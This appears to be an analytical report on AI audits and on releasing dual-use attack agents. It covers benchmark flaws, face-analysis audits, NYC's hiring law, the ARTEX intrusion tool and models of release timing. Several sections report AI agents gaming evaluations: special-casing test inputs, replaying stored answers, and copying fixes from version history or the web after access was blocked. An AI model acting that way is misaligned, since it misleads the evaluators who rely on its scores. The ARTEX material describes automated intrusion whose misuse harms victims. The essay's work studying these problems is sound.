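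Correcting the record took longer than admitting the fault. An updated copy of the February paper thanks main_horse, but its abstract still gives the speed-ups of 50 or more. The fuller revision came in September, when Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a new version of the agent on 200 of the KernelBench tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13. Once they had removed the tasks they considered flawed, more than 80 of them, it was 1.49. (The 1.49 is an average for a newer agent, so it isn't a correction of the earlier median of 1.52.)

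Two of the removed tasks show how different the flaws were. One included softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The list had only one number, so the share was always 1, whatever the earlier steps produced. A kernel that just output 1 scored a speed-up of 123 times. The other task multiplied a table of numbers by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along one diagonal. The PyTorch version multiplied by all the zeros too, which for a matrix with 1,000 rows takes 1,000 times as many multiplications as necessary. The agent's kernel skipped the zeros and was 51 times faster. That kernel did the job properly, but the comparison was unfair because any competent programmer would have made the PyTorch version skip the zeros too.

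The outside users almost certainly caused Sakana's correction. It came within four days, Sakana credited one of them, and the new harness tests each kernel on varied inputs to stop this kind of cheating. *Kernel Contracts* (2026), by other researchers, also describes the harness as a remedy for the earlier release. A general warning had less effect. On 14 February, six days before the launch, METR had reported that about 40 KernelBench tasks were flawed. Lange and colleagues knew this but used the tasks unchanged to keep comparisons simple, then changed their approach after someone showed the problem in their own kernels.

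The public archive remained useful to auditors. More than a year after the launch, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used an AI reviewer to check Sakana's kernels for 57 problems, taken from a version of the archive that already excluded suspect kernels. The reviewer found an acceptable kernel for 52 of the problems, with an average speed-up of 1.13.

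But Sakana's new harness didn't fix the flaws in other developers' harnesses. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models and found that GPT-5.5 had cheated on ReLU, a task that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The standard test used only numbers between 0 and 1, so returning the input unchanged gave the right answer. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the size of the test data and did this, for a 374-fold speed-up. Zhang and colleagues catch this by also running each kernel on the same numbers with their signs reversed.

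With stricter tests and a fairer PyTorch setting, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of that drop came from the PyTorch setting rather than from catching cheats. Some newer benchmarks check for cheating from the start. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 14.5 percent of the kernels that agents submitted, including 67 that had stored correct answers during the check and replayed them during the timed run.

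### SWE-bench and the answers in the history

SWE-bench tests whether AI agents can fix real bugs from open-source projects. Its best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks. In each, the agent gets a copy of a project from just before someone fixed a bug, and it succeeds if its own fix passes the project's tests.

The copies came with their version history, a record of every change to the code. In September 2025, users of the benchmark reported that this history included changes from after the bug was fixed. An agent could search it for words from the bug report, find the real fix and copy it. The maintainers had written code to remove the later history, but it missed some. They patched that code after users reported the problem.

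Other evaluators then checked their own results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built an AI tool to search its logs and had people confirm the cases the tool reported. Opus 4 had looked at later changes, but never at the official fix for the bug it was working on. In two of 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 had bypassed the history and downloaded newer versions of the code from the internet. The flaw was real but had hardly affected the scores in CAISI's logs, though CAISI warns that its tool may have missed some cases.

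The same search turned up a more worrying fault in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws. In one task, the agent was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the harness counted this as success. Such a score would exaggerate an agent's skill at exploiting the flaw, and a team might rely on it when deciding whether to release the agent. The benchmark's developers have since closed several such loopholes.

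NIST, the agency that CAISI belongs to, adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that do the task as intended. It cites Scale AI, which found that models did about 15 percent worse on some benchmarks when they couldn't reach Hugging Face, which hosted many of the answers.

Several organisations now take their own precautions. Epoch AI, a research group, deletes all later history and blocks network access when it runs the test, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built a stricter harness after its own model, Composer 2.5, found a fix in the history and applied it directly.

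The repair still didn't reach related benchmarks. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) describes how a model that the AI company Poolside was training gained 20 percent on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend, enough to top the public ranking, by reading the answers in the version history. Users had reported this flaw in SWE-Bench Pro the year before, and Poolside found it in other benchmarks of the same family. Poolside sent fixes to the maintainers, who responded quickly. When Poolside removed the history from its own copies, its agents looked for the answers on GitHub, and when it blocked GitHub, they tried web archives and software download sites.

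An audit can also lead people to abandon a benchmark. OpenAI helped launch SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each problem. It later had experienced engineers examine 138 problems that o3 did not solve reliably. They found serious faults, such as tests that rejected correct fixes, in 59.4 percent of them. This means that about 82 problems, or at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark, were faulty. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

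### Face analysis without access to the code

Outsiders have also changed commercial systems without seeing their code. In the Gender Shades study (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' services for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. They only needed to send in pictures, 1,270 of them, of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and read the answers. All three services made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

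Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding systems from Amazon and Kairos, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | In the first audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error for everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
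| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three audited companies had released new versions and improved most for the group the audit had singled out. Amazon and Kairos, which nobody had tested in 2017, were about as bad in 2018 as the audited companies had been in 2017. This is good evidence that being named made a difference, but Amazon and Kairos may have been improving too. The three companies also knew what kind of pictures the auditors would use.

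The second test was also worth doing because it found a higher error rate than IBM had reported for its new version. In its own check, IBM had reported an error rate of about 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, using different pictures and counting only answers the system was very confident about. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 percent for the same group.

Later events are harder to attribute to the audit. Amazon disputed the 2019 findings, then stopped selling face recognition to police in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature that guessed gender. In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues warned that companies may improve on the exact task an auditor measures and neglect the rest. Lower error rates also don't settle whether anyone should use such a system on the public.

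Private audits can work faster when the fault is a specific security hole. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computers it was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The Paraphrase Project's private warnings led makers of DNA-screening software to patch it. In both cases the auditors reported directly to the developers, and nobody had to publish the code.

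### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer that relies heavily on such a tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it every year and must post a summary of the results.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool passes 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the city's law doesn't set a minimum, and an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 can keep using the tool.

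In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give candidates. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own tool does, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that published nothing is exempt or ignoring the rules.

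The city did little to find out. It relied mostly on complaints and received only two in the first two years, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. City officials had checked 32 companies and identified one possible violation, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17.

None of this measures whether hiring became fairer, and an employer might have quietly dropped a biased tool after a bad audit. But a law that lets employers decide whether it applies to them, and requires nothing of those with bad results, gives them little reason to change. An employer with a poor ratio may prefer a fine of up to $1,500 to publishing evidence that a rejected candidate could use in court.

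### Old flaws in open code

Some serious flaws in open-source code have lasted for decades, although supporters of open source often say that many people looking at code will find its flaws. Shellshock, which let attackers run commands on many internet servers, had been in the widely used program Bash for about 25 years when someone reported it in 2014. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, leaked passwords and keys for two years before anyone noticed. OpenSSL protected much of the web, but very few people were paid to work on it.

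Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that an attacker could use to crash a machine remotely. The flaw was in the code that tracks which pieces of a message have arrived over the internet. OpenBSD's developers have audited their code for security flaws since the 1990s and are known for it, but they missed this one, which required two separate mistakes to interact.

Anthropic said that it ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, and that the runs turned up several dozen other findings. Few volunteer projects could have paid for that much expert review before.

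AI can audit research software with little manual work. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents and found that the models could cheat on 323 (16 percent). In their method, one model repeatedly attacks the scoring code while another repairs it, so nobody has to patch each task by hand.

If a student can have an AI model read all of a project's code in an afternoon, published code is less likely to go unread, which strengthens the case for publishing. But the team that wrote the code can run the same audit without publishing anything. Easier auditing therefore makes checking more likely whether or not the code is published. Publication's remaining advantage is that people with no stake in the result can choose what to check and report what they find.

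AI auditors also have trouble keeping up with agents that cheat in new ways. Poolside's AI judges are good at recognising the tricks its staff have described to them, but Adams and colleagues expect them to miss others, so people still read samples of the logs. Stronger models may need closer checking. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, the most capable of three models returned a stored answer instead of doing the calculation more often than the other two did. Telling a weaker model not to cheat didn't reliably help, and in one version of the experiment its cheating attempts rose from 50 to 95.

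Repairs lag behind discoveries, as Anthropic acknowledged about Project Glasswing. OpenBSD patched its old flaw, but when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 percent of the possible flaws the model had found. Most maintainers had only just heard about them or had not heard yet.

### When audits lead to a fix

Most of the audits that changed something reported a specific fault that the developer could reproduce. Sakana could rerun the kernel, SWE-bench's maintainers could search the history, and IBM could test similar photographs. Developers can dismiss a general criticism much more easily than a fault they can reproduce. METR's reports on Anthropic, for example, criticised the company's reasoning about risk, and there is no simple way to test whether that reasoning has improved enough.

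The reports also reached people who could fix the faults and had a reason to. Sakana and the face-analysis companies had reputations to protect, and the benchmark maintainers needed people to trust their scores. In New York, the auditor reports to an employer, which often bought the tool from another company and can't repair it.

Public pressure helped in several of these cases, but the code didn't have to be public. Access to the code or outputs mattered more for finding the fault. Nobody could have found the memory exploit from Sakana's paper, but Buolamwini and Gebru could measure error rates from the systems' outputs alone.

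Fixes lasted and spread only where someone checked again. Raji and Buolamwini found that IBM's improvement was smaller than IBM had said, and Poolside found that related benchmarks still had a known flaw. A team that invites private auditors could agree in advance to a second test on a set date and to let the auditors publish whether each fault remains.

These cases probably make audits look more effective than they are. A correction like Sakana's makes the news, while an auditor whose report a company ignores may have nothing to publish or may have signed an agreement not to publish. Nobody has followed a representative set of audits to see how many led to a fix.

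## Does release help attackers more than defenders?

Criminals can use a published attack agent to break into computers, and the people who run those computers can use it to find their weak points first. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain what determines which side gains more. They wrote during the debate over GPT-2, when many AI researchers were defending publication with ideas from computer security, and they doubted that those ideas applied to AI.

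Their framework covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it. A team using it would still have to consider the other effects of publication, such as its benefits for science and the economy.

### Who gains from a release

Publication makes little difference to attackers who could work out the knowledge themselves or get it from other attackers. It also makes little difference to attackers who can't use it because they never read research or lack the money or additional skills.

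Attackers who could use a published tool but couldn't build it themselves gain most from release. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose 1,000 criminal groups want an agent that breaks into networks. If 100 could build one and 600 couldn't get a published one to work, publication gives the other 300 a new ability.

The size of the zone depends on what the team publishes. A new idea mainly helps groups that could almost have come up with it themselves. Code helps less skilled groups, since skilled ones can write their own after reading the paper. Weights help people who couldn't afford the training. If the team adds an installer and a simple web page for controlling the agent, some of the 600 groups can use it too.

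Defenders, like attackers, gain only if the knowledge is new to them and they can use it. But for defenders to benefit, a good defence also has to be possible, someone has to develop it, and it has to reach everyone at risk. If the main benefit of publishing is a warning, the warning helps only defenders who didn't already know about the danger.

Defensive research can also help attackers. Grover, a 2019 language model, could write fake news and detect it. When its developers used the detector to filter out the fakes it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect. A forger with the same detector could filter fakes this way before publishing.

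Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common argument for publishing that another team will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten teams have similar agents, each can truthfully say that its own release adds little, and the result is ten public agents. The marginal-risk procedure of Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, takes into account what attackers can get elsewhere.

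I think the field-wide question suits a conference or a funder, which can set a rule for many teams. A single team that can't influence its rivals still has to predict what they will do. If the rivals are certain to publish, withholding the agent may only deprive defenders of it.

### Software flaws, language models and biological tools

Shevlane and Dafoe compare several fields. The last column of this table applies their points about research on dangerous viruses to a software tool:

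| | A flaw in a program | A language model that writes convincing text | A tool that helps design viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful and other people can find them | Some governments would, but many smaller groups wouldn't | Few would, if building the tool takes rare expertise or data |
| Can they use it? | Easily, if working attack code comes with it | Easily, if they can run the model | Only with laboratory skills and materials |
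| Is there a good defence? | Usually a patch that removes the flaw | Filters and detectors, which miss some text | A vaccine or treatment for some viruses and nothing adequate for others |
| How does the defence reach people? | Through an automatic update, or at once if the flaw is in a website | Platforms have to install it, and people may have to change their habits | Someone has to make it and deliver it to patients |

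AI misuse often exploits people's habits, which are harder to fix than software. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice because it usually works, and they would lose something useful if they stopped trusting voices.

In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems all over the world, changing the locks by hand. Knowledge about nuclear weapons favors attackers even more, since a design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

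Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. But the answer can differ within a field. Even in biology, Microsoft's work on disguised toxins revealed a weakness that the makers of DNA-screening software could patch.

An attack agent falls between these cases. People can usually repair the computer weaknesses it exploits, but it may look for hundreds of different ones in thousands of organisations. No single patch protects every organisation, and each has to find and fix its own weaknesses.

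### ARTEX

ARTEX is an open-source tool for penetration testing, in which security workers attack a system with its owner's permission. The user describes a goal in plain language, and a group of AI agents plans and carries out the attack. The user has to connect ARTEX to a language model because it doesn't include one.

Reports differ on when ARTEX was released. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, gives August 2026. The FBI's alert of 13 November, most of which JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints, gives July. It also says ARTEX gained an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub within ten weeks. If those ten weeks ended by 8 October, when the developer withdrew ARTEX, it was released no later than 30 July, so the July date is better supported. The earliest malicious use the FBI reports was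 in August, which may explain Greig's date.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | A developer called Autumn-27 publishes ARTEX |
| August | Earliest malicious use that the FBI reports |
| Late September to early October | An attacker breaks into several South Korean financial institutions |
| 7 October | The security company CrowdStrike publishes its findings on those attacks |
| 8 October | The developer withdraws ARTEX, and an English translation appears |
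| 13 November | The FBI issues an alert about ARTEX |
| 5 December | The FBI issues a broader warning about ARTEX and similar tools |

The clearest reported harm is in South Korea, where attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) links ARTEX to data theft there. CrowdStrike thinks the unidentified attacker speaks Chinese, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026).

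Attackers also used ARTEX against customers of ConnectWise, whose software helps companies manage other companies' computers. The FBI says they tried to sign in to more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts, but its figure doesn't show how many attempts succeeded. Greig reports that Microsoft attributed this attack to groups backed by the Chinese state.

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes another group's use of the tool for spying. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that the campaign targeted more than 200 organisations. Amazon found criminals using ARTEX to steal login details for AI services, then using the stolen logins to run the agents that looked for more.

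Nobody has published a total number of incidents. The December warning names no victims and gives no count, according to ThreatRoundup. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has said only that it responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). Some of those attacks may have involved tools other than ARTEX. An FBI official told reporters that ARTEX didn't appear to be connected to the November outages at American banks, airports and agencies, according to *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (ABC News, 2026).

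### What ARTEX added

The FBI thinks ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill run complicated attacks on many targets at once. Some attackers gained administrator-level access less than three hours after choosing a target. If the FBI is right, publication mostly helped groups that could operate a finished tool but couldn't have built one.

The methods were not new. The FBI described criminals and governments using AI "to run familiar techniques at machine speed", and people still chose the targets. ARTEX is good at finding systems that get little attention, such as old services and websites for suppliers. Human attackers could find these too, but checking every forgotten server at hundreds of companies takes a lot of work.

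Attackers could also build something similar if ARTEX were withheld. In April 2026, three months before ARTEX was released, The DFIR Report's *bissa scanner exposed ai assisted mass exploitation and credential harvesting* (2026) described a server that an attacker had left open, which held more than 13,000 files. The attacker had used two general-purpose AI agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw, to help develop a system for breaking into many organisations and sorting the stolen data.

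But the attacker had to build and refine that system, whereas an ARTEX user could download one. A state-backed group may well have been able to build its own, but even groups with that ability might prefer the free one. The Goldilocks zone describes well who gains new knowledge from a paper, but for a finished tool, it leaves out the time saved by attackers who already knew how to make one.

ARTEX also depended on models that someone else had released. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were the most common on the attackers' installations that investigators examined. The FBI mentions their low cost and says they had no observable safeguards when a user presented the work as penetration testing. Without such models, attackers would have had to pay more or get around another company's safeguards, so the publication of ARTEX doesn't account for all of the harm.

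### ARTEX after its withdrawal

When the developer withdrew ARTEX, other people already had copies. The developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and said it was intended for authorised testing.

The security company Intezer later counted the tool's control pages visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports a total of 8,427, of which 7,596 (90 percent) first appeared after the withdrawal. Fewer than ten new pages appeared each week in August, compared with between 900 and 1,300 a week after the withdrawal.

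The English translation probably helped. By 24 November the translation had almost 18,500 stars on GitHub, around ten times the FBI's estimate for the original, and users had copied it there more than 6,900 times. About 19 percent of the control pages with a readable title were in English and 80 percent in Chinese, though a page's language depends on the version installed and may not be the user's own.

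The figures show that the developer withdrew the code far too late to contain the tool. The Hacker News concludes that the withdrawal backfired, but the figures don't establish that. CrowdStrike had published its report on the South Korean attacks the day before, and the publicity could have attracted thousands of new users even if the developer had done nothing. The withdrawal might have slowed the spread a little.

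Many installations belong to researchers and to red teams, which companies hire to attack them as a test, so the number of installations isn't the number of attackers. Intezer counted internet addresses, so it counted a control page twice if the page moved to another server. Half of the pages were reachable for eight days or less, which could mean that people tried the tool and lost interest, or that attackers kept moving their pages to new servers.

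Other counts are lower because they cover less time. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reported that the internet-scanning company Censys had detected 1,465 exposed machines by early November, and the FBI soon afterwards put the number at more than 1,600. Intezer found about 4,200 online in the last week of its data. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* adds that at least a tenth of the installations in an early November count were used alongside other malicious tools. This is weak evidence of who runs them, because authorised testers use many of the same tools as criminals.

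All these counts also miss installations behind firewalls. Careful companies testing their own networks and careful spies would probably both keep the control page off the public internet, and nobody knows which group the counts miss more of.

### CyberStrikeAI and HexStrike AI

Two earlier tools show how easily people can overstate the role of a published agent. CyberStrikeAI is an open-source attack tool from a developer in China. It became widely known after Amazon's security team reported in February 2026 that a Russian-speaking attacker had broken into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. These firewalls control the traffic entering and leaving a company's network.

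Amazon attributed the attacker's reach to commercial AI services and didn't mention CyberStrikeAI. Team Cymru, a company that studies internet traffic, made the connection when it found the tool running on a server the attacker had used. This is much better evidence than a boast on a forum, but it doesn't show how many of the 600 break-ins involved CyberStrikeAI, or whether the tool did anything essential.

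The attacker probably didn't need AI to get in. Amazon didn't see the attacker exploit any flaws in the FortiGate software. The devices had login pages open to the internet, weak passwords and no second check, such as a code sent to a phone. Criminals have long used simple programs to try common passwords on thousands of machines. AI seems to have helped more after the break-in, with tasks such as writing scripts and planning how to move through a network. The attacker mostly gave up on better-defended systems and went elsewhere.

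The evidence about HexStrike AI is weaker. This open-source tool connects language models to more than 150 existing security programs. In September 2025 the security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were discussing how to use it against newly announced flaws in Citrix NetScaler, a product that manages traffic to company networks. Some claimed to have succeeded, and some offered to sell access to vulnerable machines.

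Check Point described forum posts and didn't confirm a break-in carried out with HexStrike AI. Sellers on such forums have a reason to exaggerate. When Citrix announced the flaws in August, it said attackers were already exploiting one of them, so at least some attackers could do so without HexStrike AI, though the tool might have made it possible for others.

| Tool | Confirmed | Not established | Without the tool |
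|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | Use in several real attacks, with data stolen | How many attacks, and how many installations belong to attackers | Skilled groups could build something similar, but probably more slowly |
| CyberStrikeAI | It ran on a server used in the FortiGate campaign | How many of the 600 break-ins it contributed to | Simple programs could try weak passwords, and other AI could help with later steps |
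| HexStrike AI | Forum users discussed attacking Citrix products with it | Whether their claimed attacks happened | Attackers were already exploiting one of the flaws |

ARTEX is therefore the only one of the three with strong public evidence of substantial misuse. Even for ARTEX, the evidence that attackers used it is much stronger than the evidence about what they would have done without it.

### Defenders use the same tools

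Defenders have also used published attack tools, mostly to study the tools themselves. *ARTEX, go hack yourself* (Joensen, November 2026) describes how the Danish security company Baldur ran ARTEX against its own internet domain to find out whether a target could fight back. Baldur set a trap that led ARTEX to attack itself, and eventually ran its own commands on the attacking system.

The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that two security teams have shown that a target can run code in the part of ARTEX that holds the user's login details. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* used a copy of ARTEX to test decoys. Another company, ReversingLabs, compared 184 installations based on 11 versions of the tool to find behaviour that defenders could recognise even in renamed or altered copies.

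This work has defensive value, and having the code made it much easier. But most of it protects people against ARTEX, so it mainly offsets a danger that the release had increased. It also helps attackers somewhat, because the people maintaining the copies can read about the weaknesses and fix them. Grover's developers found the same problem with their detector.

A tool improves security more if it finds weaknesses that other attackers would have exploited. The best example among published research agents is ATLANTIS, which found new bugs in open-source projects after Chin and colleagues got it working again. However, unlike ARTEX, which was built to break in, ATLANTIS was built to find and repair flaws.

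Companies could still use ARTEX to test their own networks, and some of the red teams in Intezer's count presumably do. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) recommends automated testing so that organisations can find routes into their systems before attackers do. It doesn't recommend ARTEX, and its recommendation isn't evidence that testing has prevented break-ins.

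Using ARTEX for this also risks attacking the wrong company's systems. Joensen found that it quickly started considering other companies that merely looked related to the target. An old internet address listed under a company's name might now belong to somebody else, and an agent told to test everything under that name could attack the new owner. Human testers make this mistake too, but they are easier to stop.

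Wu (2026) reports in *OpenAI admits AI model hacked Hugging Face, Chinese open-source AI helped investigate* that Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to investigate its July break-in. This is only weak evidence about whether publishing a finished attack agent would help defenders, because GLM-5.2 is a general model and the staff used it to read records of the attack.

The public record of defensive use is thus much smaller than the record of attacks, though defensive use may still have been common. A stolen database becomes news, whereas a company that runs a test and fixes an old server has nothing to announce and may not want to admit that the server was vulnerable. Security companies also have a commercial reason to publicise new threats.

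### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would count break-ins that happened because of the release and break-ins that the release prevented. Installations, stars on GitHub and forum posts can't be substituted for either. The calculation is

net effect = (attacks using the tool − those that would have happened anyway) − (attacks prevented with the tool − those that would have been prevented anyway)

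Suppose attackers use a published agent in 500 successful break-ins, and 350 of these would have happened without it. Defenders use it to prevent 100 break-ins, and would have prevented 60 of those with other tools. The release then causes 150 break-ins and prevents 40, a net increase of 110. But if 480 of the 500 would have happened anyway, the release causes only 20 and prevents 40, so it improves security overall. Researchers couldn't distinguish these cases by counting the 500 attacks, however carefully.

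The break-ins would also need to be weighted by severity, because stealing 67,000 people's details is worse than defacing a website. A tool could reduce the total number of break-ins while making the worst ones more likely.

Investigators could estimate the effect on attackers by comparing how many victims groups had before and after adopting the tool, alongside similar groups that never used it. This wouldn't be conclusive, since a group that is already expanding may be more likely to look for new tools. Decoy servers could also help show who is running the installations. The decoys' owners haven't authorised any attacks, so most of the attacks recorded would come from people breaking the rules, although a few would come from legitimate testers whose agents had strayed beyond their authorised targets.

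The effect on defenders would be easier to test. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group of hospitals or small companies to test their networks with the published agent, and the other half to use ordinary security scanners. Independent testers would later try to break into all of them. Researchers would also need to record how many weaknesses each organisation repaired, because a list of unrepaired weaknesses could help attackers if it leaked.

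Such a study should cover obscure tools as well as ARTEX. A tool becomes famous partly because criminals use it, so a sample of famous tools will make publication look more harmful than it usually is. The agents from the 21 papers with public code in Happe and Cito's audit would be a less biased place to start. Most of them may have had few users of any kind.

The comparison also depends on what the developer could have done instead. If the only alternative to publishing ARTEX was deleting it, all the defensive uses count in favour of publishing. But if the developer could have given it to a few hundred professional testers, only the benefits to everyone else count, and there is little public evidence of those so far. On the available evidence, ARTEX's release probably helped attackers more than defenders in its first few months. How much more depends on how soon those attackers would otherwise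 have had an equally good tool.

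## How long does withholding delay attackers and defenders?

Withholding a system delays only the people who have no other way to get something similar. Skilled attackers may be able to steal it, build their own or use a competitor's, while a small hospital may have to wait until someone publishes one. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models this problem mathematically and finds that restriction can delay defenders longer than the attackers it is aimed at.

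### Commey's model

Suppose a company keeps a dual-use AI model to itself. Skilled attackers and ordinary defenders each find a substitute at a random time, attackers at a rate of *a* per year and defenders at a rate of *d*. The rates are constant, so a group that has searched in vain for a year is no more likely to succeed next week than it was at the start. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is

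exp(−rate × t)

If the company releases the model, both groups have the capability at once. But the release adds nothing for a group that would have found a substitute by then anyway. If the capability is worth *q* to a group, the release therefore adds, on average,

q × exp(−rate × t)

by year *t*.

Commey assumes that skilled attackers find a substitute at a rate of a = 0.95 per year and defenders at d = 0.70, so their average waits are about 13 and 17 months. After one year, skilled attackers have a 61 percent chance of having found one, so release adds 0.39q to what they can do. Defenders have a 50 percent chance, so release adds 0.50q for them. Unskilled attackers can't steal or build anything comparable, so their rate is close to zero and release adds nearly all of q.

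| Time | Added for skilled attackers | Added for ordinary defenders | Added for unskilled attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.79q | 0.84q | Nearly q |
| 1 year | 0.39q | 0.50q | Nearly q |
| 3 years | 0.06q | 0.12q | Nearly q |

Commey chose these rates as illustrations rather than estimating them from data. With a = 0.2 and d = 1.5, release would add 0.82q for skilled attackers after a year and 0.22q for defenders. The rates are also averages, so even with Commey's figures, defenders would find a substitute before skilled attackers about 42 percent of the time.

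### Why this doesn't settle the choice

The model so far measures who gains capability, but the decision whether to release depends on what people do with it. Suppose the full capability would let defenders prevent $100 million of damage a year, while skilled attackers would cause $80 million with it and unskilled attackers $20 million. At the one-year mark, release lets defenders prevent an extra 0.50 × $100 million, or $50 million a year. It also lets attackers cause an extra 0.39 × $80 million + $20 million, or about $51 million a year, so release does slightly more harm than good. If unskilled attackers would cause only $10 million, release prevents about $9 million more damage a year than it causes.

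The capability may also be more useful to one side. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the system is five times as useful to attackers as to defenders, so release still helps attackers more. Commey also counts lasting harm separately, because nobody can withdraw a published model.

Commey then compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, immediate release of the weights with safeguards, and immediate release with almost no safeguards. Commey assumes that skilled attackers remove the safeguards but that the safeguards stop 62 percent of unskilled misuse. The safeguards also make the model 13 percent less useful to defenders.

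With Commey's standard figures, early access for defenders does best, just ahead of immediate release with safeguards. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, and each policy was best in some of them:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Immediate release with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Early access for defenders, then public release | 31.3% |
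| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Immediate release with minimal safeguards | 6.8% |

These shares aren't probabilities, because Commey chose the range of each input. Controlled access was best in 7.7 percent of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3 percent with wider ones. It did well when unskilled misuse was severe and skilled attackers were slow to find substitutes. The general benefits of openness and the danger that a controlled system fails badly affected the ranking at least as much as the speed of substitution.

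The model gives its clearest result when an adversary already has a substitute, such as a state with its own AI model. Restricting another AI model doesn't take that capability away, and it may leave defenders without a useful tool. Restriction can then be justified only by the harm it prevents other people from causing.

### The chance that a defender-first window works

In a defender-first window, selected defenders get a system before everyone else. The window gives them a head start only if they put their defences in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. Suppose defenders finish at a constant rate of *m* per year and the window lasts *w* years.

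The chance that a defender finishes in a very short interval *dt* around time *t* is m × exp(−mt) × dt. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is exp(−at). Multiplying the two and adding up the results for every moment from 0 to *w* gives

chance of success = m ÷ (m + a) × (1 − exp(−(m + a) × w))

The fraction m ÷ (m + a) is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The rest of the formula lowers that chance because the window closes.

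If m = 2, defenders need six months on average. With a = 0.95 as before, a six-month window (w = 0.5) succeeds about 52 percent of the time, and a three-month window about 35 percent. The next table adds defenders who work twice as fast.

| Window | Defenders need 6 months on average | Defenders need 3 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 35% | 57% |
| 6 months | 52% | 74% |
| 1 year | 64% | 80% |
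| No limit | 68% | 81% |

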